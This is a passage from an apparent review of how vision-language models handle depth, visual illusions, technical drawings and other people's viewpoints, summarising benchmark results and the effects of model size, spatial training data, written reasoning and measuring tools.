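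Zou and Marttinen trained a simple probe to compare Qwen3-VL-8B's internal vectors for the two objects. In scenes where height was misleading, the probe gave the right order of depth 99.0% of the time, while the model itself scored 42.8%. So the correct answer was available inside the network, and this failure doesn't come from information lost in the vision encoder. When the researchers strengthened the depth signal that the probe had found, without changing any weights, the model's accuracy rose to 71.4%. The effect was smaller on photographs, where the same change made two Gemma models worse.

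A larger model from the same family was no better at using the signal. Qwen3-VL-32B scored 45.0% when height was misleading and 34.6% when size was, compared with 42.8% and 50.2% for the 8-billion-weight version. This suggests that training on pictures where the usual cues fail, or a design that gives depth more influence over the answer, is more likely to help than a larger model.

Liu and colleagues compared their twelve multimodal models, which included GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with Depth Anything V2, a network trained to estimate depth. On photographs with several depth cues, the multimodal models averaged 60.5% and Depth Anything V2 scored 93.8%. Its task was easier, because it didn't have to process a question and a program compared the objects' depths using their exact outlines. The result still shows that a trained neural network can extract depth information from a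 single picture, which is strong evidence against a fundamental barrier.

Models don't always judge an object's real size by how large it looks in the picture. *Ill-Posed by Design* (2026) asked twelve models to estimate the real size of objects shown on their own. Enlarging an object's image by a factor of 1.4 left the typical estimate unchanged in every model, probably because the models recognised the object and knew its usual size. Such knowledge works for a mug or a door, but it helps less with comparing two cars, because knowing that both are cars doesn't show which is bigger.

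### Illusions, seen or remembered

Size illusions could show whether models make the same assumptions about depth as people, but famous illusions appear in the training data with their explanations. For *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, Watanabe (2026) therefore drew 300 new images based on 25 illusions. Some images reversed the elements that cause the illusion, and others omitted them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 answered questions about each image, with and without extended reasoning.

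When Watanabe asked what was physically true, Sonnet gave the illusory answer in fewer than 1% of cases, and Haiku in 3% with extended reasoning and 13% without it. The illusory answers returned when the question was how the picture looked, even after the prompt had given the true answer. With Shepard's tables, Sonnet nearly always named the side that people would, and it changed its answer when the drawing's sides were swapped. The Ponzo illusion, which depends most directly on converging lines, had no such effect on Sonnet. The models may not use converging lines to judge size as people do, but Watanabe didn't test people, so some of the new drawings may have been weak illusions.

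Recognition explains some of the other answers. In the Kanizsa illusion, notched discs make people see a triangle that isn't there. Watanabe turned the notches outward, which removes the effect, but the models still reported a triangle at least 90% of the time.

Older models also relied on memory when asked about real sizes. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) altered 27 classic illusions in controlled ways. *Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding* (2026) reports that when the researchers in that study made two equal shapes actually different, the models still gave the answer that fitted the original illusion. Watanabe's models detected real differences of 10% in 77% to 100% of cases in images without the misleading elements, so it remains unclear whether current models would notice a real difference inside a familiar illusion.

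### Whether drawings are harder than photographs

Technical drawings often follow different rules from photographs. An isometric drawing shows three sides of an object at the same scale, and objects don't shrink with distance. At 100 pixels per metre, the red car would be 150 pixels tall and the blue one 180, wherever they stood. Parallel lines stay parallel, so there is no vanishing point. A model that applied what it learned from photographs would misjudge the sizes.

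Engineers also draw an object from the top, front and side, but several objects can share the same three views. If cubes stacked on a two-by-two grid have a two-by-two square outline in all three views, there could be six, seven or eight cubes. *3ViewSense* (2026), which trains models to reason from such views, has to exclude ambiguous stacks so that each question has one answer.

It is still unclear whether drawings are harder for models than photographs, because the new drawing benchmarks don't repeat questions asked about photographs. *StateSight* (2026) tests whether models can count the cubes in isometric towers, including hidden ones, *CrossProjection* (2026) tests whether they can match places between different views of a design, and *LED-BENCH* (2026) covers large engineering drawings. A low score on any of these could come from the drawing style or from the difficulty of the task.

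The VRIQ scores are not a direct comparison either, but they suggest that drawings may not be especially hard for models, since the best models trailed people by about 19 points on both the abstract puzzles and the natural images. Drawings might still be harder because many vision encoders learned mainly from photographs. *DrawingsDreamer* (2026) attributes a rival system's poor engineering drawings to such an encoder, but that system was producing drawings rather than reading them.

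Models can struggle with depth even in very simple pictures. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), models saw two computer-generated views of an object made of 10 to 15 coloured cubes and had to count the cubes of each colour. People got every count right 93.3% of the time, while the best of sixteen models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so only 7.2% of the time. One Qwen model's score rose from 3.0% to 52.4% when the same cubes were laid out as flat tiles. Most of its remaining errors came from confusing gold with yellow, so it could count well when no cubes were hidden and it didn't have to combine two views.

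Impossible figures would be a purer test of reading depth from lines. The Penrose triangle looks like three square bars joined at right angles. In space, three bars of length L laid end to end, each at right angles to the other two, would finish at a point offset by (L, L, L) from where they began. An isometric drawing shows the view straight along that direction, so the two ends land on the same spot and the triangle appears to close. Each corner makes sense by itself, so a viewer has to follow the bars all the way round to tell that the object is impossible. Watanabe left such figures out because they have no single correct answer. But the question of whether anyone could build the object as drawn does have one, and a benchmark could ask it about a mix of impossible figures and similar ones that are possible.

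## Working out what someone else sees

The cars, blocks and drawings in the last section all appear from the camera's position, but some tasks require working out how a scene looks from somewhere else. A robot passing a tool to a colleague has to know whether that person can see it, and if a speaker sitting opposite says "the cup on my left", they mean the cup on the listener's right. Psychologists call this skill perspective taking. It is separate from linear perspective, since someone could judge every distance in a photograph correctly and still not know how the scene looks from the opposite side.

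Jean Piaget and Bärbel Inhelder published the classic test, the three mountains task, in 1948. A child looks at a model of three mountains and has to say how it looks from other positions. Young children tend to give their own view, which Piaget called egocentrism. John Flavell and colleagues later separated two abilities. Level 1 perspective taking, which children manage earlier, is working out whether another person can see something. Level 2 is working out how it looks to them, for example that a 6 on the table is a 9 to the person opposite.

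Adults still find level 2 harder. They make level 1 judgements quickly, by following a line of sight, but level 2 judgements take them longer the further the other person's viewpoint is turned from their own. Prunty, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models* that judgements about position divide into the same two levels. Following someone's gaze is enough to tell what is in front of them, but telling what is on their left takes a level 2 judgement if they face a different way from the observer.

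### Turning the scene

Working out what someone else sees takes four steps: find the observer, establish where they are and which way they face, convert the scene into their frame of reference, and use the converted scene to answer the question. A frame of reference is a set of directions attached to something, such as a person's own "left" and "ahead".

Let x be the distance to the camera's right and y the distance away from the camera. For an observer at (a, b), turned anticlockwise by an angle θ from the direction the camera points, an object at (x, y) is x′ to the right and y′ ahead, where

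$$x' = (x-a)\cos\theta + (y-b)\sin\theta, \qquad y' = -(x-a)\sin\theta + (y-b)\cos\theta$$

If the observer sits across a table and faces the camera, θ is 180 degrees. With the origin at the middle of the table, every point (x, y) becomes (−x, −y), which swaps left with right and near with far. For an observer on the right-hand side of the table, θ is 90 degrees and (x, y) becomes (y, −x), so whatever was far from the camera is on the observer's right. Swapping left and right works for the observer opposite but not for the one at the side.

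A printed word seen from the opposite side of a table has its letters in reverse order, and each letter is upside down. For the word "bun", the order becomes n, u, b. Upside down, n looks like u, u looks like n and b looks like q, so the word reads "unq". Reversing the order without turning the letters gives "nub", and turning each letter in place without reversing the order gives "qnu".

### Which way the observer faces

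Góral, Ziarko and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Recognition*, tested several of these steps on the same pictures. Their benchmark, Isle-Brick-V2, has 144 photographs of a LEGO figure and one object, such as a dog or a chair. They varied the object's position, the way the figure faced and the camera angle, and asked seven questions about each picture. Five of the nine models scored as follows:

| Model | What is in the picture (three questions) | Which way the figure faces | Whether it sees the object (level 1) | Where the object is from its viewpoint (level 2) |
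|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 59.0% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 100% | 64.6% | 59.0% | 39.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96.5% | 55.6% | 56.2% | 35.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.1% | 47.2% | 54.2% | 36.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97.5% | 41.7% | 48.6% | 30.2% |

Half of the correct answers at level 1 were "yes", so most of these models did little better than chance at that level. The three research assistants who wrote the answer key agreed on more than 99% of the answers. This suggests that people find the questions easy, but Góral and colleagues didn't test a separate group of people.

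Some models favoured one direction. GPT-4 Turbo answered "east" for most pictures, even after the researchers printed compass letters on them, and it gave the same answer for all eight photographs of a real person. But misjudging the direction can't fully explain the models' level 1 errors, because their scores barely improved when the prompt stated which way the figure faced. They then only had to check whether the object lay in that direction. They could usually locate the object, so the failure was at least partly in combining the two facts.

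These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores are no guide to what current ones can do.

### Reading from the far side

FlipSet tests the rotation itself, using short strings such as "81" and "pond". In *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (February 2026), Wang, Li and colleagues showed 103 models a printed card with a toy monkey on the other side and asked what the monkey saw. Each question had four options. For "81", they were "18" (correct), "81" (the camera's view), "78" (a similar-looking string) and "87" (an unrelated one). The test used 28 strings, each with the options in 12 different orders.

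The models averaged 9.0%, and the best scored 33.9%. About nine in ten scored below the 25% expected from guessing. Instead of guessing, the models usually gave the camera's view, which accounted for 75.9% of all answers and about 83% of the wrong ones.

Wang and colleagues then tested 24 of the models on each skill separately. The models averaged 90.4% on judging whether the monkey's view differed from the camera's, a simple test of theory of mind (understanding that others see and know different things). They averaged 26.1% on turning the string with no monkey involved, and 10.3% on working out what the monkey saw. If that last task required both skills and each worked independently, the expected score would be about 24% (0.904 × 0.261). The researchers conclude that models have both skills but can't combine them.

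This is convincing only for models that could turn the strings, since an average of 26.1% is barely above chance. Qwen2.5-VL-72B is a better example. It always recognised that the views differed and turned 50.5% of the strings correctly, but it gave the monkey's view only 33.9% of the time. Many of the others had hardly any skill at rotation to combine with anything. A model that can't turn a string may guess when asked for a rotation, but copy the visible text when asked what the monkey sees.

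The answer key also has a problem. Wang and colleagues describe the card as standing upright, with the monkey facing its back. The monkey would therefore see a blank card, or a mirror image if the card were transparent. But the key gives the string rotated 180 degrees, as if the card lay flat between the monkey and the camera. For "81", both readings give "18". But a "q" seen through the card looks like a "p", while the key gives "b", and the researchers counted one model's answer of "p" as an error. The bias toward the camera's view is harder to attribute to the key, because "q" is wrong on either reading. FlipSet also has no human scores and no results for frontier models from 2026.

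A test from June avoids both the monkey and the doubt about the card. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Yet Unpredictable*, showed nine small open models pictures of 342 strings and asked how each string would read after a half-turn, which is the same problem as "bun". Most models could read the strings either way up. Qwen2.5-VL-3B read 99.4% of them in both positions but predicted the turned version of only 0.3%. The best of the nine predicted 6.1%. Prompts that broke the task into steps or described the rule made no consistent difference.

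The task was also hard when the researchers typed the strings as plain text, so the trouble isn't only in vision. They then examined the internal state of one model, Qwen3.5-VL-9B. While the model worked on a prediction, its state came close to its state when reading the turned picture, but its final answer went back to the original string. At least in this model, some of the transformation seems to happen without reaching the output.

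### Viewpoints from the side

A half-turn is a special case because a model can solve it with simple swaps instead of geometry. Prunty and colleagues' Rotating Figure Task, from March 2026, shows how much difference this makes. It presents a room from above, with a person facing in any direction and a symbol such as 6 or p on the floor. The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, along with its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, which work through a problem at length before answering. In early trials the models had trouble identifying which way the person faced, so the researchers added an arrow.

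This is how often three of the models correctly said which symbol the person saw:

| Angle between the two viewpoints | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–45° | 82% | 31% | 45% |
| 45–90° | 51% | 28% | 28% |
| 90–135° | 21% | 34% | 32% |
| 135–180° | 7% | 54% | 57% |

GPT-4o-mini's accuracy falls sharply as the viewpoints diverge, as it would if the model mostly reported the symbol as it appeared in the picture. o4-mini's accuracy dips at intermediate angles and recovers when the person faces the opposite way, and o3 shows the same pattern across the level 2 questions. Prunty and colleagues attribute this pattern to a shortcut of swapping left with right, or 6 with 9, when the person faces the other way. A model that rotated the scene would not be expected to do worst at intermediate angles. People take steadily longer to respond as the angle grows, although this study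 didn't test human participants.

Reasoning therefore seems to have improved the models' use of a shortcut more than their ability to mentally rotate a scene. Even the shortcut doesn't require reasoning, since GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, also recovered at the widest angles on this question. All four models fell to chance or below as the viewpoints diverged when they had to say which of two symbols lay on the person's left or right, a task that requires both kinds of level 2 judgement.

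SpinBench provides independent evidence for the same pattern, with a human comparison. Zhang, Corcodel and colleagues (2026), in *SPINBENCH*, gave 43 models 2,739 questions about moving, turning and changing viewpoint. People scored 91.2% overall, GPT-5 78.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 75.2%. In one group of questions, the models saw objects on a table from the front and had to say how two of them would be arranged from another side. In half of these sets, the question also stated the arrangement in words. The published scores are corrected for guessing, and these are the approximate accuracies they imply:

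| New viewpoint | Information given | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back | Picture only | 97% | 100% | 98% |
| Left or right | Picture only | 69% | 58% | 95% |
| Back | Picture and words | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Left or right | Picture and words | 77% | 69% | 95% |

From the back, the models only had to swap near with far. From the side, they had to convert depth into left and right, and both models did far worse than people. Describing the arrangement in words closed only a small part of the gap, so the models had trouble with that conversion even when they didn't have to read the arrangement from the picture.

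Larger InternVL3 models improved far more at the easy case, the swap, than at the general transformation. With only the picture, accuracy on views from the back rose from about 33% with 1 billion weights to 78% with 38 billion, while accuracy on views from the side rose only from 58% to 62%.

### Acting on another person's view

The Director Task requires participants to use perspective taking to follow instructions. In the original version for people, a director and a participant sit on opposite sides of a grid of objects, and some slots have backs that hide their contents from the director. If the director asks for the small candle and the smallest one is hidden, the participant should choose the smallest candle the director can see, but adults sometimes reach for the hidden one.

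Prunty and colleagues generated 8,000 such grids for the same four models. In some instructions, the correct object depended on what the director could see. In others, it depended on the director's left and right:

| Model | Hidden objects irrelevant | Hidden objects matter | Left and right irrelevant | Left and right reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 10% | 8% | 39% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 45% | 13% | 35% | 19% |
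| o4-mini | 66% | 17% | 76% | 11% |
| o3 | 97% | 37% | 85% | 77% |

The director sometimes said "from your point of view" and sometimes "from my point of view", so always swapping left and right would fail. The model o3 handled this well, but the director always sat exactly opposite, so swapping them only for "my point of view" was enough. o3 did much worse when it had to leave out hidden objects. Text versions of the grids produced similar patterns, which again suggests that vision was not the only difficulty.

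Newer models at first seemed to have the same weakness. *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, August 2026) tested nine models on a simpler version with three coloured blocks, one hidden from the director by a partition. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models were right 71.3% of the time when reporting which blocks the director could see, but they moved the correct block only 12.0% of the time and the hidden one 77.8% of the time. Gemini 3.0 Pro made no mistakes, while seven of the nine models never moved the correct block. When the researchers removed the partition or put the director on the model's side of the table, the seven models they retested nearly always chose correctly, so those models had understood the instruction.

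People also don't use everything they know about the director's view. In the August test, the gap between reporting the view and acting on it was 59 percentage points. Earlier studies found gaps of about 44 points in adults and 59 in teenagers aged 14 to 17. The models' average is therefore poor but fairly similar to people's, and it doesn't show that one model was perfect while seven failed completely.

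In October 2026, Guo, Ren and colleagues challenged the conclusion that vision-language models can't use another person's view (*Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose*). In each of their scenes, a partition hid the largest block from the director, who said "move the largest block". When asked only which block to move, five of six recent GPT models chose the hidden block at most 7% of the time. When also asked which blocks the director could see, all six chose it more often, by 12 to 88 percentage points, even though they mostly answered the extra question correctly. GPT-6 Astra, tested only with both questions together, chose the hidden block in 2 of 800 replies.

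Guo and colleagues attribute the error to the extra question changing how a model interprets the request. After answering for the director, they suggest, the model takes "the largest block" to mean the largest one it can see itself. Changing "Which number will you move?" to "Which number does the director want you to move?" made the error much less common. When the prompt explained that the director did not know about or refer to hidden blocks, fewer than 1% of replies gave a correct report but chose the hidden block.

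The two studies' results partly conflict. In August, GPT-5.5 never moved the right block until the researchers first asked it what the director could see, and then it got 10 of 12 right. In October, the same kind of question made it do worse. The tests differed in wording, labels and scenes, and the October models were also allowed to reason. A poor score on one version of this task is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the ability. GPT-6 Astra's result is good evidence that a frontier model can use what a director sees, but the task only requires a level 1 judgement about what is visible, without mentally rotating the scene.

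### Why the camera's view wins

One possible cause is the text that models learn from. Captions usually describe a scene from the camera's side, so "a dog to the left of a man" means left as seen in the picture. Results from SpinBench's questions about faces fit this explanation. Models see a person before and after a head turn and have to say which way the person turned. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered about 97% correctly from the viewer's perspective but only 17% from the person's own, which is far below chance. Human participants had the opposite tendency, scoring roughly 63% from the viewer's perspective and 81% from the person's own. GPT-5 scored 81% and 78%, so the bias isn't inevitable. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it comes from training data dominated by first-person descriptions, which would make it a data problem, but they didn't test this by changing the captions.

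"To the left of the car" can mean the driver's left or the viewer's, so a model may understand the scene but choose the wrong frame of reference. Guo and colleagues' results show how much interpretation can matter. But ambiguity doesn't explain why models struggle with side views in SpinBench, which states the frame in every question, or the failure to turn "bun" into "unq".

That leaves the possibility that many models have no internal scene they can rotate. In November, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing Multi-View Geometry for Spatial Intelligence*, looked for one by training probes on small open models based on Qwen3.5. On SpinBench questions about a single picture, they could recover the arrangement of two objects from a model's internal state 95.1% of the time if they did the rotation themselves, outside the model. They found the arrangement already rotated to the new viewpoint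 only 33.4% of the time at the model's first mention of the objects, and 47.2% at its last. The models' internal states contained the layout, but mostly from the camera's viewpoint.

This explains the side views better than captions do, because a model with a fixed scene could still apply a memorised swap for the person opposite. It also fits the earlier result on strings, where a partly turned state did not determine the answer. But both findings come from small models, and nobody outside the companies can examine GPT-6 Astra in this way. Its scores suggest that it still has room to improve, with an average of about 73.6% on four spatial benchmarks in Fu and colleagues' comparison, though these benchmarks also cover skills other than perspective taking.

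If a trained network can acquire an internal scene, then lacking one is a design problem. Fu and colleagues added special tokens to a Qwen3.5 model and trained them to hold the scene and re-express it from each new viewpoint. Their probe then located points relative to a new viewpoint 82.2% of the time, compared with at most 37.3% in the models without this addition.

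## What more data, longer reasoning and visual tools change

Several large experiments have tested Legg's proposal to teach models visual reasoning by collecting examples that require it. The main question is whether the gains carry over to problems unlike those in the training set. Other researchers have tried larger models, longer reasoning, tools and new designs.

### Larger models

In *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (2024), Li, Gao and colleagues tested 230 models with 1 billion to 110 billion weights on 12 abilities that children acquire at different ages. For each ability, they fitted a straight line to the scores against model size. Abilities that develop late in childhood, such as working out how a machine will behave, improved with size. Seven of the nine earlier abilities improved significantly less, and perspective taking got worse. People scored 92.0%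 on perspective taking and GPT-4o scored 43.1%.

Li and colleagues attribute the falling line to a growing egocentric bias, so it doesn't necessarily mean that larger models know less about viewpoints. A small model that guesses will score near chance, while a larger one that interprets the picture well but always gives the camera's view will score below chance, as most models did on FlipSet. Formatting can also produce a false decline. In *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026), the accuracy of Qwen 3 language models on path-finding puzzles fell from 12.6% at 14 billion weights to 5.2% at 32 billion. When the software offered only valid moves, accuracy rose steadily with size and reached 10.6%.

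The decline has not continued in newer models. *Space-X* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports scores on ViewSpatial, a benchmark that includes questions about where things are from a pictured person's viewpoint. Qwen3-VL-8B got 40.3% of those questions right, GPT-6 Sol 76.3%, GPT-6 Astra 89.1% and Gemini 4 Argon 92.0%. These models differ in training as well as size, so the improvement can't all be due to size.

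Comparisons within one model family separate the two better, but their results are mixed. *Sophon* (2026) found that roughly quadrupling a Qwen model's size raised its spatial score by only 3.6 points, to 54.7%, while three flagship models scored between 77% and 83%. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* classes seven of its 13 tasks as resistant to scaling, but the classification can depend on the family. On one task about volume, larger Qwen3.5 models gained 6.4 points, while larger Gemma 4 models gained 26.8. *KidVis* (2026) reports that basic visual skills in the Qwen3-VL family peaked at 8 billion weights and fell at 30 billion. But the 30-billion-weight model uses only about 3 billion weights for each token, fewer than the 8-billion-weight model uses.

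*Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) uses 40 curves covering five series of models to estimate E∞, the error that would remain no matter how far the models were scaled. The estimate was 1% or less for 26 of the curves, but it averaged 7.3% for perception tasks and 15.5% for reasoning tasks. These figures are extrapolations, and even where E∞ is near zero, reaching it may be too expensive.

More of the same web data is unlikely to help much, because captions rarely describe spatial relations. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) tested 32 CLIP models trained on up to 2 billion captioned pictures and concluded that reaching human performance on spatial relations this way would take an intractable amount of computing power. This supports Legg's emphasis on getting the right data rather than more of it, although CLIP models are only encoders.

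### Millions of spatial questions

A program can write spatial questions by the million from 3D scans of rooms, which record the position of every object and camera. It picks some objects and a viewpoint, works out the answer from the coordinates and fills in a template. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Spatial Intelligence with Multimodal Foundation Models*, combined about 4 million existing questions with 4.5 million new ones, many of them about changes of viewpoint, which earlier datasets had mostly left out. They trained several open models on the collection without changing their architecture. These are the scores, in percent, of two models with 8 billion weights:

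| Benchmark | InternVL3 before | InternVL3 after | Qwen3-VL before | Qwen3-VL after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MindCube | 41.5 | 85.7 | 29.4 | 73.8 |
| VSI-Bench | 42.1 | 68.8 | 57.9 | 64.8 |
| ViewSpatial | 38.7 | 54.7 | 42.2 | 51.2 |
| MMSI | 28.0 | 43.3 | 31.1 | 38.1 |
| 3DSR | 44.3 | 55.5 | 53.9 | 53.2 |
| BLINK | 53.5 | 63.9 | 66.7 | 61.9 |
| SITE | 41.1 | 47.7 | 45.8 | 49.6 |
| EmbSpatial | 76.3 | 72.0 | 77.7 | 72.5 |

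The training data included separate questions from MindCube, a test of imagining a scene from a few views, and from a collection modelled on VSI-Bench, which uses video tours of rooms. InternVL3's largest gains were on these two tests. The two models gained 6.6 and 3.8 points on SITE, which draws on more than thirty varied datasets, but both got worse on EmbSpatial.

When Cai and colleagues trained a model only on matching first-person views with outside views, it also got better at finding paths through mazes. A 2-billion-parameter model did about as well as the 8-billion-parameter one on distances and simple relations, but much worse on perspective taking. The gains shrank as the data grew, and the researchers doubt that data alone will produce human-level spatial skill.

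Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) test transfer more cleanly in *Cambrian-S*. They fine-tuned one model with and without 590,000 spatial questions and compared its VSI-Bench scores by question type. Scores rose by 24 to 55 points on the seven types that the training covered. On route planning, which it didn't cover, the score rose from 24.6% to 36.6%, compared with about 28% for guessing. On 3DSR, a separate test with photographs, the score fell from 54.5% to 54.0%.

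### How a score can rise without the skill

The largest gain in that experiment was in counting objects, from 18.1% to 73.5%. But a program that always gives the most common answer, without watching the video, scores 62.1%, because most rooms hold similar numbers of things and the scoring gives credit for near misses. GPT-4o, which had no such training, scored 46.2%. A model can therefore gain more than 40 points by learning the most common answers. That can't explain all the gains, since always giving the most common answer scores only about 30% on object sizes, where the trained model reached 71.4%.

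*Why Far Looks Up* (2026) reports that existing spatial benchmarks consist mostly of pictures in which the usual perspective cue gives the right answer. A model that has learned to rely on this visual shortcut can therefore score well on them.

Testing a model on new questions from the same source won't reveal either shortcut. In *GRAID* (2025), fine-tuning an 11-billion-parameter Llama model raised its score on unseen questions from 31% to 80.7%, but those questions came from the same street-scene dataset as the training questions. The researchers therefore also planned tests on a different dataset and on question types left out of training.

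Removing the pictures is a more revealing check. A model the MindCube team fine-tuned on its own kind of question scored 51.7% with pictures and 50.7% without them. Cai and colleagues' version of InternVL3 fell from 85.6% to 52.5%, so it did use the pictures, but with text alone it still scored almost 20 points above the 33% expected from guessing. When Cai and colleagues reordered the answer options and required a correct choice every time, their model scored 75.6% and the MindCube team's scored 23.1%.

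In another check, Li and colleagues altered the pictures in 45 questions so that the opposite answer became correct. Many models, including GPT-4o and some of the largest they tested, did well on the original pictures but worse than chance on the altered ones.

Outside tests usually show a real but smaller gain. *Reconstruction as Spatial Evaluation* (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on up to 50,000 examples, and the model's average score on ten public spatial benchmarks rose from 61.0% to 65.1%. In *SpatiaLab* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model gained 5 to 12 points on three outside tests. Even a large gain can depend on the form of the question. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that training raised LLaVA-NeXT-7B from 62.8% to 85.9% on another benchmark's multiple-choice questions about spatial relations. On true-or-false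 statements, the largest gain among three models was about 3 points.

Concentrated training can also cause forgetting. Yang and colleagues found that training only on spatial questions cut one model's score on a general video test from 77.0% to 55.2%. Mixing in a similar amount of ordinary video data kept that score at 77.3% but lowered the VSI-Bench score from 69.2% to 65.1%. This mixing is a form of replay, and it might also limit the losses in other spatial training.

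The best evidence for Legg's view comes from frontier models. Experts wrote each MMSI question by hand, so a model can't learn the test from a template. GPT-5 scored 41.8% in 2025. In Zhang and colleagues' tests from November 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 71.6% and Gemini 4 Argon 74.2%. People score 97.2%, so the gap between models and people has roughly halved in a little over a year. General-purpose models have also far overtaken the small specialised ones. Spatial data, model size, longer reasoning and better encoders may all have contributed, but nobody outside the companies knows how they trained the frontier models.

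### Reasoning in words

Writing out the steps before answering helps models much more with mathematics than with pictures. In *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs*, Kancheti, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) compared the same models' answers with and without written reasoning on thirteen spatial benchmarks. Reasoning lowered accuracy by 3% on average. They also tested eight models that other teams had made by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B to reason, and seven scored below the original.

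To find out why, they replaced the pictures with plain grey ones and added the option "cannot determine from the image". Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose that option 76.4% of the time when it answered directly but only 43.4% when it reasoned first. One of the reasoning models described a cave at the bottom of a grey picture, below some trees. Once a model has written down a detail like that, it treats the detail as a fact in later steps.

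The effect was much weaker in OpenAI's models. Across five of them, from GPT-4o to GPT-5, reasoning changed the average by no more than about 1.2 points. Their reasoning was much shorter, which may have given them less room to make things up. Newer models can benefit more, as Claude Opus 5.5 did when it judged whether blocks would fit through gaps. Long reasoning also made Qwen 3 models three to five times as accurate on the path-finding puzzles, which were already in symbols. *Can MLLMs Reason Beyond Language?* (2026) found the same division within one benchmark, where reasoning helped with deduction but did little for 3D questions or spotting differences, and sometimes made the results worse.

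Teaching a model to reason about space in words hasn't worked well either. Cai and colleagues trained InternVL3 on questions about relative direction, using either answers alone or written reasoning, which included maps of the scene in text. The model scored 40.6% when trained on answers alone, and between 17.0% and 31.8% when trained on the three styles of reasoning. The longest style averaged almost 4,000 tokens per answer. They found that long descriptions of a scene tended to contradict themselves.

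### Tools that measure the picture

Tools let a model get new information from the picture instead of reasoning further from what it has already written. The simplest tools crop and enlarge the picture, which helped Yao and colleagues' Qwen model with fine detail. Space-X uses tools to measure the scene. To answer "Standing beside the chair and facing the door, where is the table?", it can call one program to outline the objects, another to estimate their depth and a third to estimate which way something faces. It then converts the positions into the observer's frame of reference, as in the rotation formula for perspective taking.

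The underlying model stays fixed. A second agent reads the records of failed attempts and revises the tools and the rules for using them, such as a rule to check whose left the question means. Zhang and colleagues developed the system on four other datasets and then tested it on these benchmarks. With GPT-6 Sol, the scores were:

| Setup | ViewSpatial | SPAR | MMSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 53.2% | 57.2% | 53.9% |
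| Codex, which can write and run programs | 56.9% | 59.0% | 56.4% |
| Codex with the spatial tools | 70.3% | 65.1% | 60.6% |
| Space-X | 80.0% | 70.4% | 66.3% |

Running code added only 2 to 4 points. The measuring tools added more, and on two of the three tests the rules for using them added about as much as the tools themselves. Space-X also made fewer calls to the spatial tools than Codex, 3.2 per question compared with 4.6. It guards against the common mistake of using an object's distance from the camera as the distance between two objects.

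The improvement was uneven. On ViewSpatial questions about which way someone faced relative to the camera, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 37.9% to 96.0%. On questions about directions from a person's viewpoint, where it already did well, it gained only 1.4 points. All four frontier models had started between 37% and 42% on the facing questions, although their other scores differed widely. A specialised model with only 3 billion weights, from the team that made the benchmark, scores 87.7% on the facing questions. Part of the problem may therefore have been how the frontier models interpreted them.

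On MMSI, the tools helped stronger models less, adding 12.4 points for GPT-6 Sol, 6.1 for Astra and 4.3 for Gemini 4 Argon. Still, Legg's standard applies to an artificial agent, which may use tools. The main measuring tools are also trained neural networks, so their success is further evidence against a fundamental barrier.

### 3D inputs and imagined views

Developers can also build such measurements into the model. Spatial-MLLM adds a second encoder trained to reconstruct 3D scenes. In Cai and colleagues' comparison, it scored 46.3% on VSI-Bench, against 27.0% for an ordinary Qwen model of similar size, but it scored lower than the Qwen model on MMSI, BLINK and EmbSpatial. *SpatialMind* (2026) adds geometric features at several levels and reports good results on spatial tests overall, but limited benefits for 2D tasks such as jigsaws. A 3D encoder can supply depth information, but the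 model still has to learn when to use it. *COOPER* (2025) leaves more of that choice to the model, which can produce a depth map or an outline of the objects as a step in its reasoning.

A world model is a network that predicts what a scene will look like next, or from somewhere else. Yang and colleagues proposed one for long videos after Cambrian-S failed at them. On a test of recalling where odd objects had appeared, Cambrian-S scored 38.3% for 10-minute videos and zero for videos of two hours or more. The team added a part that predicts the next frame and treats a large error as a surprise. The system uses surprises to select what to remember and to detect when a new room begins. Scores rose well above those of Gemini 2.5.

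*Solving Spatial Supersensing Without Spatial Supersensing* (2025) disputes what this gain means. A simple image encoder that looked at each frame separately, with no language model or long-term memory, almost perfectly solved the recall test. In the counting test, the video never returned to a room, so a system could count the objects in each room and add up the totals. When the critics repeated the same video several times, the number of distinct objects stayed the same, but the method could not reliably recognise a room it had already counted. Therefore, neither the original failure nor the improvement is good evidence about world models.

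People often answer questions about another viewpoint by picturing it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Representing the Unseen*, tested whether a model does better if it is given such a picture. They used 3D scans of buildings, so they could render the true view from any position. GPT-6.1 Sol saw one starting view, read an instruction to move and answered multiple-choice questions about the new position:

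| What the model received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The question only | 31.0% |
| The starting view | 57.2% |
| The starting view and a generated view of the new position | 54.7% |
| The starting view and the true view | 66.1% |

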